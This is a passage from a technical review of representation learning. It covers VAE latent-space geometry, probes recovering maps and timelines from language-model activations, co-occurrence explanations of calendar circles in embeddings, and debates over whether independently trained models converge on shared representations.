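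Such examples are weak evidence about mechanisms. GPT-3 might have had one procedure for adding and applied it to the wrong numbers when the words were unfamiliar. Kumar and colleagues also argue that a larger model could stop making an error and still be fractured, as the perfect skull shows. This is true, but it means that behaviour can't show whether a model is fractured.

The analogy is also open to the objection that the skull network is tiny and fits one picture, in which a regularity such as symmetry occurs once. A language model is trained on a vast number of examples of a regularity such as addition, and a separate mechanism for each would use a lot of its capacity. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection themselves and suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether its representation becomes unified at some point, but they did not run the experiment.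 They reply that new scientific ideas will always have few examples, so fracture would persist where it does the most harm.

Studies of transformers' internal representations are more encouraging, at least for simple data. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers on synthetic sequences with five independent hidden factors. For factors with three states each, a code for every combination would need 242 dimensions (3⁵ − 1), while separate codes for the factors would need only 10 (5 × 2). During ordinary training, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance fell to 10. Gradient descent therefore doesn't always entangle independent factors, but this result doesn't show that each factor has a single mechanism behind it, which is what "unified" requires.

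### Walls, islands and folds

In the skull experiment, the objective could not distinguish the two solutions. An objective can also add structure of its own, and variational autoencoders are a well-studied case. An ordinary autoencoder compresses each picture to a point. A variational one assigns each picture a small Gaussian cloud, draws a random point from it and reconstructs the picture from that point. It minimises

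loss = (average squared reconstruction error) / (2σ²) + β × KL

where σ is the assumed noise in the data and KL measures how far the clouds are from a standard Gaussian. For one coordinate, a cloud with mean μ and standard deviation s has

KL = ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The KL term is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1, and grows as the cloud moves away from the centre or shrinks. Accurate reconstruction requires the clouds of different pictures to stay apart, but the KL term pulls them all towards the same spot. The number β sets the balance between reconstruction and compression.

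Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, worked out what this balance does to a simple data set in which each class consists of a single picture. The best reconstruction at any point of the code is an average of the pictures, weighted by how probable each one is there. Take two equally common pictures, a and −a (measured from their mean), with clouds centred on m and −m. The reconstruction is then

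f(z) = a tanh(mz/s²)

which turns smoothly from one picture into the other. Kalinin calls the transition region a wall. Points inside it decode to blends of the two pictures, although the data contain no blends. A microscopist who saw this between two crystal structures might take the blend for a real intermediate state.

Lowering β narrows the wall, but slowly. The strength of the separation depends on the ratio |a|²/(2βσ²). Cutting β to a hundredth of its value raises this ratio from 10 to 1,000 but only reduces the wall's width, s²/m, from about 0.13 to 0.06, in a code whose overall standard deviation is 1. If the ratio falls below ½, the two clouds coincide and the code no longer distinguishes the classes, which is known as posterior collapse. Distances between classes grow only with the logarithm of how different the pictures are, so they are a poor measure of physical difference.

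Rare states get distorted further. The code has to be centred on zero overall, so if one class makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, the rare one lies 19 times further from the centre. Its cloud is also narrower, because the loss is an average over pictures and squeezing a rare class raises it only slightly. The class can end up as a small, isolated cluster at the edge of the map. In one calculation, a class with 5% of the data had 0.2% of the probability under the standard Gaussian from which a user would draw new samples, so random generation would almost never produce it.

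A rare state that resembles a blend of others may get no region of its own in the learned representation. In Kalinin's example, a rounded square in a data set of circles and squares can be lost in the boundary between the two. Blurring all the shapes before comparing them made this more common. The rounded square was equally frequent with and without blurring, but the measure of reconstruction error had changed.

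Folds can appear when there are more hidden factors than coordinates. If a code had one number for both the position and the colour of a disc, increasing that number could move the disc from left to right while it was red, then back again while it was slightly bluer, and so on. Two discs at the left edge with almost the same colour could then have codes nearly two full sweeps apart. In the idealised model, the best number of sweeps is about √(2A), where A measures how much the second factor matters for reconstruction.

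Trained networks follow this theory only partly. When Kalinin gave networks three factors but only two coordinates, they usually dropped or mixed the third factor instead of folding it. In an experiment on handwritten zeros and ones, raising β brought the two classes together, as predicted. The theory also predicted that the wall would widen, but its measured width shrank. Kalinin attributes this partly to the measurement, which used the centres of the clouds and ignored their spread.

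Another experiment compared training objectives on the same digit images. A variational autoencoder grouped the images largely by digit. A network trained only to predict the amount of ink in each image arranged them almost along a line, with different digits side by side if they used similar amounts of ink. Kalinin then trained hybrids on both tasks and varied the weight of the ink prediction. At high weights, the code varied more smoothly with the amount of ink, but reconstruction got worse and neighbouring points were less likely to be the same digit.

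### Teachers and children

*Different representation learning objectives recover distinct latent structures* (Cao, Kyriakides and Vrasidas, 2026) reports a similar conflict in real data. The data came from questionnaires from preschools in Cyprus, with 139 items about the wellbeing and work of 96 teachers and 82 items about children's behaviour. Matching the teacher and child data gave 757 teacher-child pairs.

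One study first applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, to the children's items and divided the children into four behavioural groups. It then trained a contrastive network to give the teacher and child in each pair similar vectors. When all 757 children were ranked by similarity to each teacher, the correct child was among the top ten in 56.14% of cases, compared with 1.98% for PCA. But the contrastive vectors contained almost no behavioural grouping, and a linear probe that used them to predict the children's scores on a standard difficulties questionnaire had an R² of −0.045.

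A third model learned to match pairs and predict behaviour at the same time. Its vectors formed much clearer clusters, with silhouette scores (1 means perfectly separated) of 0.34 to 0.59, compared with about 0.08 before. But its top-ten score fell to 4.36%, and its R² for difficulties was still negative, at −0.009. Cao and colleagues conclude that the data contain more than one meaningful structure and that no single representation recovered both equally well.

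The evidence for each structure is weaker than this suggests. The network placed the correct child first in only 7.27% of cases, although even a perfect model could not have scored above 96/757, or about 12.7%, because all of a teacher's pupils share the same teacher answers and only one of them can rank first. A bigger problem is that Cao and colleagues describe no held-out pairs for this test, so the network may have memorised which answers belonged together. Teachers also filled in the questionnaires about the children, so a teacher who tends to choose extreme answers would skew both halves of a pair in the same way.

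The four behavioural groups are doubtful for a different reason. Cao and colleagues first tried a method that can return zero clusters, and it classed all 770 children as noise. They then used k-means, which always returns as many groups as the user requests. The groups differ strongly in behaviour, but they were bound to because the same items were used to define them. They range from well adapted to high risk, so they could be sections of one continuous scale.

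Even the conflict between the two objectives may come from how the third model combined them. The matching loss started at about 30 in the contrastive model, but the combined loss started at about 5,061, so the behaviour loss probably dominated early training. Cao and colleagues tested only one combination, so Kalinin's hybrids, which used several weights and five runs of each, are better evidence of a real trade-off.

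### Artefacts or several real structures

Two objectives can recover different structures from the same data without either structure being an artefact. An objective that rewards position and one that rewards colour would produce different codes for the disc, and both variables are real. Similarly, anyone can check both the amount of ink in a digit image and the digit's identity against the picture. *Constrained latent state modeling* (Quellec, 2026) treats meaningfulness as relative to the application. It separates the properties a researcher wants from the objective meant to produce them and the test that checks for them.

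A code can be useful without all its features being real. The blends inside a wall correspond to nothing in Kalinin's two-picture data, and the rounded square moved on the map when only the method of comparing shapes changed. A structure that exists in the world should survive such changes of method, or at least predict something not used in training. For the questionnaires, this would mean testing the network on teachers who weren't in the training data, with someone other than the teacher rating the children.

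## Calendars, dates and maps in language models, and what word statistics explain

Researchers have found calendars and maps in the activations of language models trained on text alone, so these structures must have come from words. Researchers disagree about whether such a structure is a model of the world or a record of which words people use together, but it may be both.

### Circles, curves and coordinates

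In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders. These split activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at a time. In both models, the days of the week and the months of the year each lay on a circle in calendar order. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century also lay in order along a curve.

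Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map from the Llama-2 models. They compiled six lists of names with known locations or dates, ran each name through the models and saved the activations at its last token. They trained linear probes on part of each list to predict latitude and longitude, or the date, from these activations. The table gives R² on the remaining names for probes using activations from 60% of the way through the network.

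| List | Names | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

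Probes with a hidden layer did hardly better than linear probes, so a linear probe can read almost all the information about place and time in the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

They also described how a probe could produce such a map from activations that don't contain one. Suppose the activations contain a separate yes-or-no feature for each country and nothing else about location. The probe can then weight the feature for Norway by Norway's latitude and the feature for Kenya by Kenya's. It would place every Norwegian town near the middle of Norway, but the geography would come entirely from the probe's training labels.

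To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one country at a time from the probe's training. For each place, their error score was the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was withheld. The probe tended to put withheld countries in the right direction but at the wrong spot. Withholding a century of historical figures barely changed the error (0.115 against 0.119). They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe converts into the ones people use.

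### From word counts to sine waves

The same shapes appear in static word embeddings, which have no layers. These embeddings give each word one vector, the same in every sentence, learned from which words occur near each other. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) computed such vectors from English Wikipedia and found the circle of months, the curve of years and a rough map of the US states. They also worked out mathematically why these shapes arise.

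Their theory starts from a table M with one entry for every pair of words. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur close together, and P_i and P_j are the frequencies of the two words, then

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

The entry is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they appear together more often. Methods such as word2vec approximately find the vectors whose inner products best match M. These vectors are built from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector assigns a number to each word, and multiplying it by M only scales it by a constant, its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the embedding, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, so eigenvectors with large eigenvalues contribute most.

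Four seasons are enough to see how this produces a circle. Suppose each season has an M of 1 with itself (three times chance), 0.4 with the seasons next to it (one and a half times chance) and 0 with the opposite season. Applying M to a pattern then replaces each season's number with that number plus 0.4 times the numbers of its two neighbours. In the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), winter gets 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 1, and spring gets 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0. The pattern comes back unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1. There are four such patterns:

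| Winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.2 |

The first pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so it disappears when we centre the embedding by subtracting the average vector. The two patterns with eigenvalue 1 then dominate. With each pattern scaled to length 1, they put winter at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71), which is a circle in calendar order. The last pattern adds a small third coordinate, 0.22 for winter and summer and −0.22 for spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found the same bend in the real months and called the plots "Calendar Pringles".

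The circle doesn't depend on the particular values 0.4 and 0. If M depends only on how far apart two words are on a cycle, a property called translation symmetry, its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. The values determine only the weight of each wave, and when the association between words fades smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the most weight. In Wikipedia, M for two months depends mainly on the interval between them and falls roughly exponentially as that interval grows.

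Years don't wrap around, so their waves have free ends, like the sine wave that was the slowest feature of the disc wandering between two walls. The two slowest waves together trace an open horseshoe, and faster ones add ripples. A linear probe can recover the date by adding up surprisingly few of these waves to approximate a straight line. If the association between years falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) over half the timeline, then by the theory's formula the slowest wave alone predicts the date with an R² of about 0.95. A high R² for dates is therefore weak evidence of a detailed timeline. Maps need more waves, because halving the theory's bound on the squared error takes four times as many waves on a map but only twice as many on a timeline.

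Some features of the real embeddings are unrelated to the calendar or geography. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. "May" sits off the circle of months in static embeddings because it is also a verb. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, the leading component for US states separated two-token names, such as New York, from one-token names. This component is an artefact of how the model splits its input into tokens, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

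The proofs apply only to word embeddings. For Gemma 2 2B, the evidence is that its representations of months, years and states form shapes similar to those in word embeddings, which makes a common origin likely. Retraining a language model on text with altered statistics would test this directly.

### Removing every link between the months

In an experiment by Karkada and colleagues, word vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order after the researchers removed the statistical effect of phrases that mention months together, such as "from March to April". They set M to 0 for every pair of months, as if months appeared together only by chance. They edited the table of statistics directly rather than deleting sentences, which would also have affected other words. They then computed 1,000-coordinate vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The inner products of the month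 vectors came close to the values that had been removed.

The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. In the toy example, we can add nine words to each season, such as "snow" and "ski" for winter, making forty words in all. As before, M is 1 for words in the same season, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. The two circular patterns now have an eigenvalue of 10 instead of 1, and setting M to 0 among the four season names lowers it only to 9.91. The season names still form a circle, at 91% of the other words' distance from the centre, because "winter" still occurs with "snow" and "ski" while "summer" does not. An embedding with as many coordinates as words could reproduce the zeros exactly, but one with far fewer keeps only the strong patterns that many words share.

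Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that every seasonal word i has a time of year tᵢ when it is most common, and that its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g peaks at 0 and falls off on either side. If words depend on each other only through t, averaging over the year gives co-occurrences that depend only on tᵢ − tⱼ. Translation symmetry then follows from a latent variable, the time of year, and no longer has to be assumed. The eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the edit affects only the 144 entries for the months, so its effect on the leading patterns vanishes as the vocabulary grows.

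In a smaller experiment, they computed vectors for only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the links between months removed. The months came out in order, but lost that order when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. However, they chose seasonal words whose vectors aligned strongly with those of particular months, so "seasonal" here means "associated with certain months". Dated text, such as newspapers, would provide a measure of seasonality that doesn't depend on the month names.

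Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) also found the circle, using a different kind of model. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, they trained autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia. When each list was compressed to 1,000 numbers, the months formed a circle, and the vector for "Christmas" pointed towards December. This overlap in direction helps the network because a passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas".

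Their synthetic test shows that the statistics alone don't determine the geometry. The data had twelve features with cyclic correlations, like the months. A nonlinear autoencoder with fewer than six hidden dimensions arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it stored them in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own direction and the circle disappeared. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce individual features, so it uses their correlations only when it has few dimensions. Word embeddings are trained to reproduce the co-occurrences themselves, so they keep the circle even with many dimensions. The cyclic pattern comes from the text, but whether it appears in the representation also depends on the training objective and the size of the network.

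### The same probes on static embeddings

If word statistics produce these shapes, static embeddings should also do well on Gurnee and Tegmark's probing task. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on their places and historical figures, using the same split into training and test names. Like control tasks for probes, this test gives a baseline that a decoding result has to beat. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. Three public sets of embeddings reached an R² between 0.50 and 0.59 for coordinates and between 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for Llama-2-7B.

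Averaging puts static embeddings at a disadvantage, because it can't tell Georgia the country from Georgia the state. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to that article and from the articles it is linked with. These vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. On those names the results were:

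| Representation | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death | Median error for figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the name's words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the name's words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
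| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

So a fixed vector for the right person predicts their dates about as well as Llama-2-7B does, as measured by R². Barenholtz also describes the article vectors as matching Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, on coordinates. Their R² is similar, but the typical error is twice as large for the article vectors. Because R² squares the errors, it depends heavily on the few worst misses, and Pythia places the typical town much more accurately than you would expect from its R².

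The article vectors also have two advantages over a language model. Each vector is already tied to a specific place or person, whereas Llama-2 has to identify it from the name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, which supplied most of the place names. Barenholtz therefore presents them as proof that fixed word associations can be enough for most of the decoding accuracy, but does not claim that Llama-2 relies on nothing more. Llama-2's layers clearly contribute something, because averaging its input vectors over a name's tokens gives an R² of only 0.52 to 0.60, far below what its later layers achieve.

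Barenholtz applied the same baseline to two claims about internal states. Tagliabue and colleagues had found a direction in 25 language models that separates sentences about pain from matched controls. Averaged word vectors separated them with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, where AUC is the probability that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control. The language models scored 0.91 to 1.00 and were much better at separating pain from intense pleasure. In stories written to convey one of twelve emotions without naming it, word vectors identified the emotion 41% to 51% of the time, against about 8% for random guessing, so the other words in a story still indicate its emotion. These comparisons don't cover the experiments in which researchers changed a model's behaviour by steering it.

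### Countries, centuries and withheld continents

Barenholtz then asked what kind of accuracy the language models add, comparing them with an oracle that knows only which country a place is in and guesses that country's average coordinates. The oracle reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the models. Nearly all the variation on a world map lies between countries, so R² provides almost no information about whether a representation places towns correctly within them.

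Within countries, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions. The correlations were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude with Llama-2-7B, and 0.06 and 0.05 with GloVe. Barenholtz concludes that the language model outperforms GloVe mostly at sorting places into the right country, which richer word associations would also improve.

Two results suggest that this understates what Llama-2 contains. First, a probe trained on the whole world uses most of its capacity to tell countries apart. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that country membership could predict and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing the information that static embeddings contain about position within countries lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Second, Gurnee and Tegmark's probe of the same model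 reached an R² of 0.80 for places in the United States. Barenholtz did not reanalyse that list, and state membership could explain much of the score, as country membership does for the world, but the model clearly contains some information about position within countries.

The oracle for historical figures is less informative. Knowing the century of a person's death gives the date to within a hundred years, which is enough for an R² that rounds to 1.00 on a list covering almost three millennia. Llama-2's median error was 95 years, so it often missed the right century. No representation meaningfully ordered people who died in the same century. The comparison therefore shows that the scores reflect a coarse timeline.

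Withholding whole groups from a probe's training data is a better test than a random split of whether the probe merely looks up labels. When each continent was withheld in turn, probes on every representation did worse than guessing the mean. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both on random splits. When the Americas were withheld, the Llama-2-7B probe's median longitude error for cities there was about 150 degrees.

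If the activations contained latitude and longitude as two straight axes, the probe could have found those axes from the other continents. Its failure is good evidence against such axes, but it doesn't rule out a curved map. The sine-wave theory gives one reason to expect this failure. Weights that combine several waves into a straight line over one range generally don't produce a straight line outside that range, and the Americas and Oceania lie at the two ends of the longitude scale. Gurnee and Tegmark's easier test, which withheld single countries, produced errors well below chance level.

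Dates generalise better. Barenholtz divided the figures into five periods and withheld each in turn. Llama-2's overall R² was only 0.19, mostly because the probe did badly on the earliest and latest periods, where it had to extrapolate. For the three periods in between, the median error was 97 to 133 years, close to its usual 101. Guessing the mean death year of the remaining figures would be off by more than 300 years for people who died between 1600 and 1814. Unrelated labels for each century would not let the probe date people from a withheld period, so the activations must represent the centuries in order. But GloVe also represents them in order. Its errors for the middle periods were 156 to 183 years, also close to its usual level. The co-occurrence theory predicts this, since people use similar words for neighbouring periods.

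### What a model does with its circle

Knowing where a shape comes from doesn't tell us whether the model uses it. GPT-2 has a circle of months but correctly answered only 10 of 144 questions like "Four months from January is", which is no better than guessing. Mistral 7B got 125 right and Llama 3 8B got 143. Engels and colleagues changed the position on the circle from one month or day to another and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the model does read the month or day from the circle.

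However, Llama-3.1-8B seems to calculate months by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that, to work out which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and only then converts 14 to February. When the researchers transplanted the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The reverse transplant usually produced 14, or sometimes 114. The same 28 neurons in one layer carried out the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. At that stage, a probe could not reliably find a circle for the answer. The circle appeared only several layers later.

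Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the space between the points on the weekday circle in the same model. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the representation of Monday towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues confirmed these shifts, but clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

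Gupta and colleagues then moved Wednesday's representation up to halfway towards the next or previous day and asked the model when a train would leave. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a separate direction, which distinguishes early from late, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. Sentences that were ambiguous between two days didn't produce representations in the gaps between days either. Instead, they moved the representation from one of the days towards the centre of the circle. The researchers therefore describe the weekdays as seven separate states arranged in a circle.

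This fits the co-occurrence theory, which explains where words lie but implies nothing about the empty space between them. A curve drawn through a few points is the analyst's addition unless other data lie between those points. In the case of months, dates fill the gaps. When Karkada and colleagues treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, the static vectors of the 365 dates traced a closed curve.

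### A text statistic and its cause

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made an early version of the argument that these maps are only a text statistic. In *muddles about models*, a reply to Gurnee and Tegmark, he argued that correlating cities with what people say about them is "no substitute for a map", and pointed to work from 2009 and 2017 that had already recovered rough geography from text with older methods. Gurnee and Tegmark cite such work, but note that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Barenholtz's comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's own lists largely supports Marcus on this point, although Llama-2 is considerably more accurate than the static embeddings.

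Marcus also reports two objections from the computer scientist Ernest Davis: the extracted map puts many North American cities in the Atlantic, and its longitude runs from −180 to 180 degrees without joining up. Both problems may be due more to the probe than to Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe to predict longitude as an ordinary number, so its output could not wrap around, regardless of what the activations contained. Linear regression also pulls uncertain predictions towards the average of the training data, which moves American cities east into the ocean. Davis proposes a test that avoids this problem by asking the model for the distance between two cities and checking whether its answer matches their misplaced positions.

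On the other reading, the geometry in text comes from the world that the text describes. People write about skiing when there is snow, and they mention neighbouring cities together because trade, roads and governments connect them. The experiment with the months supports this reading, because the circle survived the removal of every direct link between month names. Whatever preserves the circle must affect a large part of the vocabulary, and the time of year is the obvious candidate. The two readings hardly conflict, since Barenholtz shows how much of the geometry is available from word associations, and Karkada and colleagues explain how a real latent variable could have produced it.

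The text preserves that variable, but in a distorted form. Karkada and colleagues note that "ski" goes with December more than with August, which is true of English Wikipedia but the wrong way round for Australia. Barenholtz found that the words with vectors closest to the names of eastern places included British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those closest to western places included "ucla" and "purdue", the names of American universities. These words track longitude because of where the British Empire was and who writes about American colleges. If Indian newspapers switched to American spelling, embeddings trained on them would probably place Indian cities further west.

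The evidence supports the claim that both static embeddings and language models recover a latent variable for months and dates, up to some bending and stretching. The evidence for places is weaker because country membership accounts for most of the accuracy. To show that a language model has more than word associations, researchers would need cases where the associations point to the wrong place, as Barenholtz suggests. The Falkland Islands would be one such case, because they lie off the coast of Argentina but much of what people write about them resembles writing about Britain.

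## Whether independently trained models arrive at the same representation

A language model learns about coastlines from text, and an image model from photographs. If both recover the structure of the world behind their data, their representations should resemble each other. Researchers can test for this resemblance without knowing the true latent variables. Agreement alone would not show that either model is right, as the wandering disc example illustrated. But if the models disagreed completely, it would be hard to argue that both had recovered the same structure.

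### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, pictures and texts are the shadows, and the events that produced them are the objects.

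Huh and colleagues compared which items each model represents as similar, because the vectors of two models have different lengths and axes and can't be compared directly. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used captioned images as the items.

Their main measure is the overlap between mutual nearest neighbours. For item i, N_A(i) is the set of k items whose images lie closest to its image in model A, and N_B(i) is the set of k items whose captions lie closest to its caption in model B. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear in both sets:

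mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose k is 2 and the images closest to a photograph of a lighthouse show a harbour and a beach, while the closest captions describe the harbour and a church. The lighthouse then scores ½. The score doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does take the strength of the similarities into account. For each model, the researcher subtracts the average vector and makes a table of the inner products between all pairs of items. If the two tables are A and B, then

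CKA = Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. The copied code and the rotated code of the coloured disc score 1 on both measures, because rotation leaves distances unchanged. The copied code and the twisted code contain the same information but have a CKA of only ⅓, so a low score can mean that two models arrange the same information differently.

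Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours across language and vision models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours tended to match those of the vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, which means that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours, while chance would give about 0.1 of a neighbour. They left open whether the gap between this score and a perfect 1 is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with each other and found that the models that solved more benchmark tasks were more alike.

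Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. The first is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. The second is that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. The third is that networks prefer simple solutions, a preference they expect to grow with size. All three are hypotheses. The theorem on low-degree bias supports an explanation that combines many tasks with a preference for simplicity, while the trained copy of the skull picture is a reason not to rely on simplicity alone.

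Huh and colleagues also proved convergence in an idealised world. A contrastive learner there has to tell events that happen close together in time from randomly paired events. At its optimum, the inner product of two items equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, the pictures co-occur with the same probabilities as the captions, so both learners end up with the same table. Real captions leave things out, and a picture cannot easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues give themselves. They expect that models can then agree only up to a limit set by the information the two sources share.

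### Chance agreement in wide and deep models

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two reasons why larger models would score higher on similarity even if their representations had nothing in common.

The CKA expected by chance depends on width, the number of dimensions in a representation. If two models give n items unrelated Gaussian vectors with d independent dimensions, their expected CKA is about d/(n + d). For 1,024 items, this is 0.2 with 256 dimensions and 0.8 with 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower, but these scores still tend to rise with width. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) at any width, where k is the number of nearest neighbours compared for each item.

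Model depth can also inflate similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs, while models with 24 and 40 layers offer 960, and the highest of 960 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144. When Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated random layers, the best CKA score rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

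Their correction, null calibration, measures the chance level directly:

1. Shuffle the captions so that images and captions no longer belong together, using the same shuffle for every layer.
2. Repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including the choice of the best pair of layers.
3. Do this several hundred times, and set the threshold τ at the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores and the observed score together.
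4. Rescale the observed score s so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

An observed score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 gives a calibrated score of (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.125. A larger model with an observed score of 0.36 and a threshold of 0.30 would have a calibrated score of (0.36 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.086. The larger model would therefore look better aligned only before the correction.

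Gröger and colleagues then repeated the Platonic experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs) on the same 1,024 images and captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

They concluded that models converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships", which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Distances did not match across models, even between nearby items. A version of CKA that counts only close similarities showed no alignment after calibration. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agreed on all distances would also agree on all neighbours. The result weakens the evidence for global convergence but does not show that it is absent, since a correlation of 0.45 is not zero.

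### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Comparing neighbour overlap with CKA mixes two differences, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by adding local measures that depend on distances and global measures that ignore them.

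The global measure compares the models' minimum spanning trees rather than distances. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all items with the smallest total length. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of those links that appear in both models' trees. All 204 pairs of models scored above chance on both the neighbour and tree measures, and both scores generally rose with model size.

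To bring in distances, You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight:

w = exp(−|ln d_A − ln d_B| / t)

Here d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two models, each divided by the 90th percentile of that model's distances, and t sets how much mismatch to tolerate. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for t = 1, 0.39 for t = 0.1 and almost zero for t = 0.01. The table shows the average share of the original calibrated score that remained.

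| Tolerance t | Neighbours | Spanning trees |
|---|---|---|
| No distance requirement | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

You et al. conclude that relations converge at both scales, while distances converge much less. The falling percentages are weak evidence for this, because a smaller tolerance t lowers every weight for the same mismatch. At t = 0.01, even a 1% mismatch removes almost two thirds of a link's weight. The scores at the two looser settings are roughly what would result if the lengths of shared links differed by 10% to 17%, which is not a large disagreement. The trend with model size is better evidence. Larger models agreed more about which items belong together, but this advantage shrank as the tolerance became stricter and distances had to match more closely.

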